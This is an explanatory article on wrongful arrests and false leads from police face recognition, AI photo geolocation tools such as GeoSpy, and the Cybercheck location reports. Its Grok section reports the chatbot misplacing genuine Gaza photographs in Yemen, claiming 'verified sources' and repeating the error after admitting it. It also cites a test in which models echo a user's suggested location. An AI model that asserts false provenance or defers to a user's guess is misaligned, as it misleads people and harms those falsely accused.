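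The chief, Dave Zibolski, defended the process in March 2026, noting that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had issued the warrant. But he also said that "investigative errors" had occurred and that his officers should not have used the face recognition tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Lipps is seeking $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

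Jalil Richardson's case came from the same sheriff's office that had searched for Dillon's face. In April 2025 a man told the office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a Jacksonville supermarket car park. Action News Jax reported that investigators had a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had handed over and video of the car park. The software gave Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, an "85% match". The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from separate photo lineups.

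Richardson found out about the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he says he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, at the time of the sale. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

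In both cases the defence supplied the evidence after the arrest. A phone call to Richardson's employer would probably have produced the time sheets much earlier. Investigators can often check employment and bank records without alerting a suspect, who could run or destroy evidence.

Distance alone should have made all three matches doubtful. A search of a statewide or national gallery finds the closest lookalike wherever that person lives, and most people in such a gallery live far from any particular crime. An address in another state doesn't clear anyone, because criminals travel, but somebody has to explain how the matched person came to be at the scene. In Dillon's case, the explanation also had to fit the witness's description of the suspect as a regular.

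### Why a lineup cannot confirm a face match

Photo lineups helped turn the matches into arrests in the Dillon and Richardson cases. Officers normally build a lineup by choosing a suspect and adding "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent and the witness guesses, the witness will usually pick a filler, and the police will know the choice is wrong.

A face search weakens this protection. Dillon's lawyers point out that the software returns a suspect because he resembles the culprit, and officers then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. Suppose the culprit has a long jaw, deep-set eyes and thin fair hair. The search finds an innocent man with all of these, and an officer adds five men of his age and build who also have thin fair hair. The innocent man is now the only one who looks much like the person the witness remembers. Showing all six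 photographs together, as the officer in Dillon's case eventually did, also encourages a witness to pick the closest match.

A witness's lineup pick can be weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect came from a face search, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a lineup 60 per cent of the time. The witness picks an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time if an informant named him, but 30 per cent of the time if a face search found him because he looks like the culprit. Suppose also that before the lineup, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not. If the witness picks him, the probability of guilt rises to 92 per cent in the informant's case (0.60 / 0.65) but only to 67 per cent after the face search (0.60 / 0.90).

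A second witness's choice may add almost no evidence of guilt if the suspect really does look like the culprit, because a resemblance that fools one witness is likely to fool the other. The same figures would put the probability of guilt at 80 per cent after both of Richardson's witnesses had picked him (0.36 / 0.45), but only if they made their mistakes independently.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the car seller. That would normally be a reason to trust them, but they still picked a man who was at work in another state. The office also said the buyer's lineup included "other potential suspects". If some of the other photographs showed suspects instead of people known to be innocent, the lineup was weaker still, because police were less likely to recognize a wrong pick as a mistake.

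A witness with a good memory may notice that the lookalike is the wrong man, so Dillon's lawyers go slightly too far when they argue that the witness "merely repeats" the face match. A firm rejection would be valuable evidence that the search had failed. Participants in Argueta and colleagues' experiment usually avoided the lookalike, though less often when the search had covered many more images. A witness's choice from a lineup should therefore count for much less when a face search produced the suspect than when the police found him another way.

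### Officers comparing faces by eye

The Fargo detective's comparison of photographs had a similar weakness. The software had already selected Lipps for her resemblance to the face on the card, so an officer who looked at more photographs of her was likely to see a resemblance too. Dillon's lawyers cite two earlier cases in which an officer visually confirmed a false match. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, and he spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that the police could have checked. Maryland transit police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022.

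The untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study made the same mistake even without knowing the algorithm's result. Training does not remove the problem. The ACLU complaint cites average error rates of about 30 per cent for professional facial examiners on simulated face search tasks, though this figure may include missed matches as well as wrong choices. These results concern only the difficulty of comparing faces. An officer also knows that the software listed this person as a possible match, and may have seen a score beside the name.

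Dillon's lawyers argue that a precise-looking score gives an officer a false sense of scientific certainty. His case fits that argument, because the score passed from the sergeant's email to the investigator's notes and then, in the same words, to the judge, without anyone explaining what it measured. Richardson's wife says an officer told the family that the 85 per cent result was the reason for the charge. Neither case can show what the officers would have done without a score, since they also thought the faces looked alike.

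### "One tool in a large toolbox"

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. It told Action News Jax that the software was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that investigators had used it only to develop a possible suspect. The lineups and "other information" came afterwards, and a judge found probable cause.

This argument has some merit. An officer decided to apply for the warrant, and investigations need leads. Informants and anonymous callers also give police wrong names. When a face search points to the right person and other evidence confirms it, the case rarely makes the news, so the known failures are a poor guide to how the tool performs overall.

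But the other tools in these cases mostly did not test the match. The state attorney's office said that the 85 per cent match and the two witnesses were enough for probable cause against Richardson, but the witnesses had chosen from lineups that resulted from the match. The sheriff's office did not say what the other information was. In Fargo, the reported check was a second look at photographs. Jacksonville Beach police did run an independent check by searching the plate cameras, but the judge never saw the result.

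The sheriff's office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". An officer who likewise mistakes the score for a probability may read 85 per cent as strong evidence of guilt. When Action News Jax asked what percentage investigators consider sufficient to pursue a lead, the office said it was working on an answer.

Written policies did not prevent the arrests. Jacksonville Beach's policy requires officers to make the agency's "own identity determination" and not to rely solely on the search. The lawyers note that the policy does not explain what counts as one, so an officer could reasonably think that a photo lineup was enough. ID Tech reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating face matches only as leads when one of their detectives pursued Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after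 Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, and he is suing over his arrest.

In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Wessler (2024), an ACLU lawyer, argued that officers who heed the warning and take further steps can make matters worse. A lineup after a false match, for example, gives the police a witness they would not otherwise have had. Wessler was on the legal team for Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest in Detroit led to a $300,000 settlement and new safeguards.

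A judge's approval is also a weak safeguard if the judge sees only what the police choose to include. Zibolski defended the Lipps case by citing the prosecutor's and judge's reviews, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office cited a judge's finding in Richardson's case. The application in Dillon's case also went through a prosecutor's office and a judge, but neither could consider a plate search or a phone call that the officer had not mentioned.

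### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that, as of 10 June 2026, 15 people in the United States, including Dillon, were known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face match. Wessler had counted at least seven in April 2024. Dillon's lawyers say that in more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo lineup.

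Some cases begin when a business, rather than the police, runs the face search. FindLaw mentions Jason Killinger, a truck driver who sued the Reno police in Nevada after a casino's face match led to his arrest.

The count roughly doubled in about two years, but that doesn't mean that wrongful arrests did. Some of the cases were old ones that had only just come to light. The dates in the ACLU's complaint show how long that can take:

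| Person arrested | Police force or place | Arrest | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 months |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 months |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
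| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |

Because of delays like these, people wrongly arrested in 2026 may not appear in any count for years. The June list is already out of date. It names ten states whose police have made such arrests but omits Kentucky, whose police arrested Osorio in 2024.

Another case emerged in September, that of a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville whom Payne (2026) calls Nick in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Sheriff's deputies arrested him at work and charged him with using the internet to try to entice a 13-year-old girl into sex. He was innocent, and the episode cost him $45,000. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case. Expungement protects people like Nick from a false record, but it also removes documents that could be used to count such cases. A few months before Nick's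 case emerged, the state attorney's office had said it knew of two cases, Dillon's and Richardson's, in which the sheriff's face recognition had helped to produce the wrong suspect.

A useful error rate would be the share of arrests following a face match in which the police had the wrong person. The 15 known cases across the country can't supply that rate, because neither the total number of such arrests nor the total number of wrong ones is known. Comparing the 15 with the number of searches would make errors look very rare, but most searches don't end in an arrest. In their original complaint, Dillon's lawyers put searches on FACES alone at more than 8,000 a month, or about 96,000 a year.

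The list can't show how much of the harm to particular groups comes from the software either. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of the people on it are people of colour and that Black people are the largest group. That fits the higher false-match rates NIST found for African faces, but it could also reflect whom the police search for and whose photographs are in their galleries.

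The known cases probably also overrepresent people who could prove they were somewhere else. Lipps had bank records from another state, and Richardson had time sheets. A man who lives ten streets from the crime and spent the evening alone would find it much harder to show the software was wrong, and he might plead guilty to get out of jail sooner.

Some disputed matches are never resolved. In 2015, police in Jacksonville arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after a FACES search using a poor photograph. Dillon's lawyers write that the algorithm rated the match as low confidence, yet an analyst told officers that Lynch was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he never obtained enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

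## How AI locates a photograph, and how far off it is

A photograph without a usable face can still help someone find a person, because buildings, plants and shop signs may show where it was taken. Phones often store coordinates in the image file, but many social media sites remove them on upload. Geolocation software works from the visible scene instead. Unlike a face match, which is either right or wrong, an estimated location can be off by 50 metres or by 15,000 km, so any claim about its accuracy has to include a distance.

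### Map cells, reference pictures and clues

One method divides the world map into cells. Developers train a neural network on photographs with known coordinates, and the network then scores every cell for a new photograph. The software reports a point in the top-scoring cell, often its centre. If the cells are squares 50 km wide, the centre of the correct cell can still be about 35 km from where the photograph was taken. Smaller cells would reduce that error, but each would contain fewer training photographs. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between resolution and class imbalance, in which some cells have far more examples than others. A tourist district may supply thousands of photographs and a farming region almost none, so the network has little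 basis for choosing the farming region.

Retrieval works more like a face search. The software compares the photograph with a gallery of reference pictures and reports the location of the most similar one. This works well for landmarks, which are distinctive and widely photographed, but badly for streets that resemble each other. Suppose a builder put up the same terrace of houses in 20 towns and the gallery covers only 19 of them. The software will match a photograph from the twentieth town to a house in one of the other 19 because, as in an open-set face search, some picture in the gallery always ranks first.

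The gallery can also be out of date. The makers of the geolocation tool GeoSpy use street-level pictures from Bee Maps. Bee Maps reports that they found some other image sources too old to be reliable.

Searching the web gives a system a much larger gallery of pictures to compare with the photograph. The system in *GeoSearch* (2026) looks for matching pictures online and passes the text of the pages it finds to a language model. Some of its errors still exceed 2,500 km. In some failures, similar structures existed in several places and the search results were ambiguous. In others, the photograph showed plants, mountains, food or vehicles that could have been almost anywhere.

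Vision-language models can locate a photograph from clues in it, without a matching picture. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed one photograph in Jakarta. The model identified the place name "GAMBIR", a railway company's mark and the National Monument in the distance, which together pointed to Gambir station. A model with access to maps and street-level pictures can then compare the scene with the place it first guessed.

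This method fails when a model draws the wrong conclusion from a clue. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes how xAI's chatbot Grok mistook a flood in Spain for one in Venice. Models often based later reasoning on an early mistake, so those that got the place wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

Places that look alike also mislead these models. In August 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 of them on its own holiday photographs, one of which showed a Ferris wheel behind the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. According to Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, many older models chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only Google's AI Mode named the right town.

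A user's guess can also affect the answer. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a photograph with a hint about its location. Claude Opus 5 repeated the suggested place in 19 per cent of trials, and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 42 per cent. The suggested place was sometimes close to the true one, so repeating it was not always a large error. But if an investigator asks whether a picture shows a particular housing estate, the model may only repeat his suspicion.

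### Measuring the error

Testers measure the error as the great-circle distance, which is the shortest route over the Earth's surface between the estimated point and the true one. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, the haversine formula gives:

d = 2r × arcsin(√(sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2)))

Here r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The formula includes cosines because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. An error of 0.01 degrees in latitude equals about 1.1 km anywhere. The same error in longitude equals 1.1 km at the equator but 0.7 km in London.

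A test then reports the share of answers that fall within certain distances of the true location. Grainge and colleagues use 1, 25, 200 and 750 km, which they call street, city, regional and country level. These names are generous, since a circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square km, nearly the area of England. The distances also vary between tests. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), a study of ways to hide location clues in photographs, sets the city threshold at 10 km.

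An average can mislead, because a typical answer may be close while others are very far off. Zhang and Cheng tested models on 300 street panoramas from large cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49 per cent of them within 1 km of the true location, so its median error was just over 1 km, but its mean error was 141 km. The researchers suggest that a model either finds a decisive clue or has to guess from vague ones. A model that recognises only "Spanish colonial architecture" may choose Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to choose a spot 200 km outside one of them.

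Jin and colleagues' results for 500 dashboard-camera pictures from 18 European cities show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 73.6 per cent of the pictures within 5 km and 74.4 per cent within 10 km, so hardly any answers were between 5 and 10 km off, but 12.8 per cent were more than 100 km off. Blurring the text in the pictures lowered the share placed within 1 km only from 55.2 to 50.2 per cent, so signs were rarely the only useful clue.

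Some tests borrow the scoring system of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where street pictures come from. In Zhang and Cheng's version, an answer that is d km off scores 5,000 × e^(−d/1492.7) points. An answer 10 km off scores 4,967 points, more than 99 per cent of the maximum, even though it is useless for finding a house.

### What the models achieve

Grainge and colleagues tested 25 vision-language models on four collections of photographs, after removing any location data from the files. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. It placed 61 per cent of pictures chosen to resemble social media posts within 1 km of where they were taken, compared with 23 and 19 per cent for two collections from the photo-sharing site Flickr. On 500 street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6 per cent even within 100 km.

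The 61 per cent figure comes from photographs that are unusually easy to locate. About 85 per cent of them contain text, and about half were taken in the United States. A photograph of somebody's back garden would usually contain far fewer clues. The researchers also asked every model for a "speculative guess", so the results do not show how often a model would have declined to answer.

Newer models do well in cities, but they rarely locate a photograph closely enough to pick out a building. *Where or Who?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol in October and November 2026. The models placed 7.5 and 5.7 per cent of Flickr photographs, respectively, within 100 metres of the correct location, and less than half a per cent of street views.

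Even the Flickr figures may slightly overstate how well the models would locate a new photograph, because the models could have seen the Flickr photographs and their coordinates during training. Eight of Gemini's 342 answers within 100 metres, and five of GPT's 260, matched the true latitude and longitude to four decimal places.

| Test | Photographs | Model | Share of answers within the stated distance |
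|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Like social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Grainge and colleagues | Street views worldwide | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km |
| Zhang and Cheng | Panoramas of large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% within 1 km |
| Jin and colleagues | Dashboard cameras, European cities | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% within 1 km |
| Jin and colleagues | Dashboard cameras, European cities | GPT-5.2 | 25.6% within 1 km |
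| *Where or Who?* | Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.5% within 100 m |
| *Where or Who?* | Street views | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% within 100 m |

The photographs used in these tests differ too much for the table to rank the models. City streets have more signs and distinctive buildings than country roads, and a panorama shows the view in every direction. The two models tested on the dashboard-camera pictures can be compared directly, and one came within 1 km of the correct location more than twice as often as the other. A user who has read that "AI" can locate photographs may be using the weaker model. Newer models are not always better, either. Bellingcat found GPT-5 considerably worse at this task than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model.

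Other tests let a model move through street-level pictures before it answers. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human baseline. GPT-5 Mini's mean error was lower than Gemini's, but still 900 km. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was on average 19 km off in one set of rounds and 11 km off in another, while GPT-5.5 was more than 130 km off in both. These averages cover only the rounds in which the model gave an answer. An investigator who has only a single photograph can't let the model explore the surrounding area for more clues, such as street signs.

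### Why "street level" does not identify a home

Suppose a model places a photograph within 1 km of the right spot, in a town with 3,000 residents per square km. A circle with a 1 km radius covers 3.14 square km (π × 1²), so it holds about 9,400 people. The answer would count as correct at street level in a test, but anyone who went to the exact coordinates would probably reach the wrong home. A 500-metre radius would hold about 2,400 people, and a 100-metre radius about 94, or roughly 40 households.

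These figures also assume that the true location is inside the circle. Nearly half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates for the European pictures were more than 1 km from the true location. A reader cannot tell from the coordinates alone which estimates are that far off, and whether a model's stated confidence helps is a separate question.

Even a perfectly accurate location shows only where the camera was. A man photographed in a kitchen may be visiting a friend's home, and his name still has to come from another source.

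### GeoSpy and its promise of exact addresses

Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, promises that its specialised tool, GeoSpy, can trace a photograph to a specific building. GeoSpy's founder, Daniel Heinen, built the first version with his brothers as a side project, according to *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025). Heinen compares using a general chatbot for this work to doing surgery with a chainsaw. His company sells GeoSpy mainly to police.

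On its blog, GeoSpy put the accuracy of its first system at 1 to 25 km and claimed that a later model, SuperBolt, could come "as close as 1 meter". Graylark renamed GeoSpy as Raven in April 2026. Its *From pixels to intelligence* (2026) now advertises exact addresses to within 3 metres, but gives no supporting test results.

The company's demonstrations suggest how the tool narrows a search from a region to a single house. *LAPD Eyes 'GeoSpy', an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) describes a video in which a user crops doorbell-camera footage to show one house in the background. The tool searches Los Angeles and returns coordinates, a street address and a street-level view. Another video shows a menu of other areas, including Las Vegas and Memphis. Limiting the search to one city rules out similar-looking houses elsewhere, but if the investigator chooses the wrong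 city, any match will be wrong.

Graylark's page also shows the kind of misleading percentages common in face search. It gives an estimate in Austin, Texas, with "94%" confidence and a radius of 1.2 km. Four neighbourhoods are listed below it, marked 94, 87, 81 and 76 per cent. The camera can have been in only one of them, so these figures, which add up to 338 per cent, cannot be the probabilities that each neighbourhood is right. They may be similarity scores.

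Until January 2025, anybody could use a free version of GeoSpy. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some members of GeoSpy's online forum had asked for help finding particular women. Heinen and other members objected. A day after 404 Media asked Heinen for comment, the company closed the free version and limited access to police, government and business customers. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, is both a business customer and an investor.

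Heinen told the Los Angeles police in 2024 that GeoSpy cost $5,000 a year per user for 350 searches. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported in February 2026 that the department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida had bought access. These were the first confirmed police purchases. In an email, the sheriff's office called the tool promising for "developing investigative leads", the same role police policies give to face search.

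Graylark's evidence of success comes from unnamed customers. In one account, police used an Instagram picture of a fugitive's car to find him within 20 minutes, in a new development with almost no public map data. In another, a deputy chief credits the tool with an arrest from a single photograph of a window. Neither account includes the number of failed searches or what else the police knew.

Outside testers have had mixed results. 404 Media found that the free version correctly located a San Francisco video in which a hotel sign was visible and a grainy security-camera image from New York. It placed a picture of the Los Angeles fires too far south, in Huntington Beach. The explanation for the wrong answer mentioned the beach, the hotels and the shape of the coastline, and sounded as convincing as it would have for a correct answer.

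Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who tried GeoSpy, told Cox that it was "not very accurate" in his experience. But in Indicator's *Facebook hoax merchant gets truthed by Trump*, Silverman called it the most effective AI geolocation tool he had tested. Both could be right, because the most effective tool may still often be wrong. They may also have used different versions. The public version identified a city or area but not a street, according to heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, and Heinen has described the police version as more powerful.

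### The Gaza photographs that Grok placed in Yemen

The best-documented harm from a wrong location involved a general chatbot and affected people who had shared a genuine photograph. On 3 August 2025, the French member of parliament Aymeric Caron posted a picture of an emaciated girl in Gaza. When users of the social network X asked Grok where the picture came from, the chatbot answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018.

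In fact the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had taken the picture in Gaza City on 2 August. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, AFP, 2025) reported that many people shared Grok's answer and that Caron was accused of spreading disinformation. Caron called Grok a "dangerous tool for misinformation", according to *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (Brussels Signal, 2025).

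Brussels Signal adds that Grok identified the picture as a Tyler Hicks photograph published in the New York Times in 2018. The mistake resembles a retrieval error, in which a system matches a new photograph to a well-known older one with a similar subject. Grok also falsely matched two people, giving one starving child the name of another.

When users challenged Grok's answer, it replied that it relied on "verified sources". It later acknowledged the mistake but placed the photograph in Yemen again the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot does not change its training data. The French company Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also placed the picture in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's own articles.

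Grok misplaced other pictures from Gaza that summer. It placed another of al-Qattaa's photographs in Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused the newspaper Libération, which had published it, of manipulation. It also misidentified an Associated Press picture of a girl pleading for food as one taken in Iraq in 2014, according to Dirga (2025) in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*.

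*False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) describes a similar error involving a US senator's post, which included pictures of a malnourished child that Jehad Alshrafi had taken in Gaza for the Associated Press. Grok placed them in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016, and users filled the replies with its answer. The German broadcaster DW checked the agency's records, which named the mother and child and gave the date and the refugee camp. Unlike a second chatbot's answer, those records did not depend on what the scene looked like.

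### Whether anyone has been arrested or raided

None of the reporting on GeoSpy and Grok described above identifies anyone who was arrested or raided by police, or harassed at home by private users, because AI had put a photograph in the wrong place. Quintin warned in January 2025 that inaccurate results could lead to "wrongful arrests based on faulty information", and later warned of false accusations and harassment. These predictions are reasonable, but he did not report a case, whereas wrongful arrests after face searches have been documented.

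One possible reason is that a location is easier to check than a face. An officer can compare the number of windows, the position of a drainpipe or the shape of a kerb in the photograph with those at the actual place. A difference in one fixed detail may rule the place out, unless somebody has altered it since the photograph was taken. The check is weaker for indoor pictures and for identical houses on the same estate, and it only helps if the officer does it.

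There may also be cases that nobody has connected to GeoSpy. Police purchases of the tool became public only in 2026, and some wrongful arrests after face searches took years to become known. Graylark, which makes GeoSpy, withholds the names of its police customers and the details of their investigations.

The evidence on stalking is similarly incomplete. 404 Media documented requests for help finding women's homes, but not whether anyone used GeoSpy to find a woman's home or went to the wrong house.

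## Phone, internet and number-plate records that point to the wrong place

Phones, computers and cars leave traces of where they have been. In August 2022, police in Akron, Ohio, received a three-page report that seemed to use such traces to solve a murder. It came from Global Intelligence, a Canadian company that sold police a system called Cybercheck, which the company said could place a suspect at a crime scene. According to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), the report placed the suspect at the scene on the wrong day.

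Two years earlier, gunmen in Akron had fired at people getting out of a car, wounding two adults and killing a 20-month-old boy. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza. They got a warrant for his phone's location data from the carrier Sprint and served Google with a geofence warrant, which asks for the devices recorded near a place at a given time. Neither company's data put Mendoza or his devices on the block of Fifth Avenue where the shooting happened. The Cybercheck report did, with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent. According to the report, his "cyber profile" had contacted two wireless devices near the address after 9 pm.

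The shooting happened on 2 August 2020, but the report was for 20 August, apparently because a police employee had typed the wrong date into the request. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then found a second report with the correct date. It was otherwise identical, including the networks, the time of day and the 93.13 per cent.

Global Intelligence stood by both reports and told Wired that a profile often appears at the same place on another date. For that to explain these reports, two separate visits would have had to match in timing, length and a score given to two decimal places. More likely, the date made no difference to the result. If so, the 93.13 per cent could not have been the chance that Mendoza was there on the night of the shooting.

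### What Cybercheck's maker could not show

Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that a cyber profile combines a person's names, aliases, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Building one involves record linkage, so a mistake can attach a stranger's account or device to the suspect. Mosher said that more than 700 algorithms then searched public data for wireless networks the profile had contacted, with no human involvement after an investigator entered the case details. The service cost as little as $309 a case. Akron's $25,000 contract, which NBC News reviewed, covered 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence".

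The claim about public data is hard to believe. When a phone contacts a router, any record of the contact is normally on the phone, on the router or in the network's logs, none of which is public. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company whose courses Mosher had taken, told Wired that an analyst would have to intercept the signal or gain access to the device or the logs.

Cybercheck also kept no record of its sources. Nobody outside the company could find out how it had tied Mendoza to an email address in the report, or how it arrived at 93.13. Mosher testified that there was far too much data to store, and that a skilled investigator could find the same results on the web. He also testified that the software had about a million lines of code. According to Malarcik, experts who examined it in another case saw only a couple of hundred lines, which searched public websites.

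In November 2022 Mosher told a court that only one of about 2,900 location searches had turned out to be wrong, but some of his police customers reported problems. An email provider told Ohio's state investigators that an email address Cybercheck had linked to a suspect had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where a suspect had supposedly contacted a router, and found that the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never had a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst said the suspects Cybercheck supplied in a missing-child case were "completely false".

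Aurora's police said Cybercheck had helped in two of five cases. In another case, it placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, where they had been living. But the Illinois sergeant who received that report couldn't use it to get a search warrant, because it came without evidence. Years later, a shop worker recognised the mother from a television programme.

By 2023, police had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases in 40 states, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. It fared poorly in court once defence lawyers began to question it. Prosecutors in Mendoza's case withdrew the Cybercheck reports two days before a hearing on their reliability, and later withdrew Cybercheck evidence in three other murder cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was sentenced to at least 15 years. His plea does not show that the reports were reliable,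 since an unreliable method can sometimes identify the right person.

In a Texas murder case, a report linked Sergio Cerna's profile to a printer near where the woman's body lay, with a stated accuracy of 97.25 per cent. Nobody could find the printer. Prosecutors dropped the report halfway through a hearing, and a jury convicted Cerna without it.

Adarus Black's lawyers did not challenge Cybercheck, and he is serving a life sentence for a drive-by murder. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he was at the scene, and jurors later said they would not have convicted him without Mosher's testimony and report, according to The Week. An appeals court upheld the conviction. Black has not been shown to be innocent, but the jury relied on a location that nobody could check.

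A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable. In several Ohio cases, judges ruled that the evidence could not be used unless the defence could see the source code. An appeals court overturned such rulings in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to whether the software worked. Wired reported the next month that the company's work in Ohio had dwindled and that the local sheriff was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

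Mosher had told a Colorado court that he had been an expert witness in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said that he had not testified in one and that the other had never led to charges. The company and an American prosecutor, Brian Stano, both blamed a misunderstanding. Stano said in court that his office would not investigate, NBC News reported.

### How a phone estimates its position

Ordinary phone location data comes from physical measurements that experts can examine. A phone's receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Radio signals travel about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second changes a measured distance by 30 metres. Walls weaken the signals, and tall buildings reflect them, which lengthens their path.

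Indoors, a phone relies more on Wi-Fi, comparing the routers it detects and their signal strengths with a database of router positions. If a family takes its router to a new home, the database may for a while place nearby phones in the old street. Mobile masts give the roughest estimate, because one mast can serve several square kilometres and a phone does not always connect to the nearest one.

The phone or the company behind it combines these clues into a point with an error radius. In *United States v. Chatrie*, a bank robbery case in Virginia, Google told the court that it aims for a 68 per cent chance that the device is within that radius. Even if Google meets that aim exactly, about 32 of every 100 devices are outside their radius.

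A circle that contains the device more often has to be larger. If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, the chance that the device is within a distance r of the point is:

P(r) = 1 − e^(−r² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error along one axis, such as north to south. The chance reaches 68 per cent at 1.51σ and 95 per cent at 2.45σ. A circle with a radius of 100 metres at 68 per cent therefore needs a radius of about 162 metres to reach 95 per cent, which makes its area 2.6 times as large. A reflected signal or an outdated router position can cause a much larger error than the bell curve predicts.

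A phone recorded inside the area covered by a geofence warrant may really have been in the next building or on the road outside. The culprit's phone may also be missing from the results because it was switched off, left at home or recorded as outside the area. So the lack of any Google record of Mendoza at the scene did not prove that he was elsewhere.

### The search of Ruby Johnson's home

In January 2022, police in Denver treated the middle of such a circle as an address. It was the home of Ruby Johnson, a 78-year-old who lived alone. According to the ACLU of Colorado, whose lawyers represent her, a thief had taken a truck from outside a hotel with six firearms, two drones, $4,000 in cash and an old iPhone inside. The truck's owner looked for the phone with Apple's Find My app, which displayed a red dot on Johnson's home and a blue circle around it.

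*Appellee Ruby Johnson's Answer Brief* (Karlsgodt, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) argues that the circle covered about six properties and that the phone could not locate itself more precisely. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court overturns $4 million jury award for elderly woman* (2025) describes the circle as covering several homes on multiple blocks. If the phone was certainly inside the circle and equally likely to be at any of six properties, there was a 17 per cent chance that it was at Johnson's. If the circle, like Google's circles, had only a 68 per cent chance of containing the phone, the figure falls to 11 per cent. These figures are rough, because the phone is somewhat likelier to be at a house in the centre than at one on the edge, but they are far from certainty.

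According to Karlsgodt and colleagues, the detective, Gary Staab, testified that the red dot was his only reason for choosing Johnson's home over her neighbours'. The truck's owner had driven to the house and not seen the truck, though there was a garage that could have held it. Police officers who went to look saw only Johnson, who was doing nothing suspicious.

Staab and his sergeant, Gregory Buschy, had doubts about relying on the Find My app. Colorado Politics reports that a prosecutor told Staab she had used it and believed it was reliable, and that the phone's owner told Buschy it could find a phone "within feet". Both may have described their own experience accurately. Find My can be very precise when a phone has good signals, but the large circle on the owner's screen showed that this estimate was imprecise.

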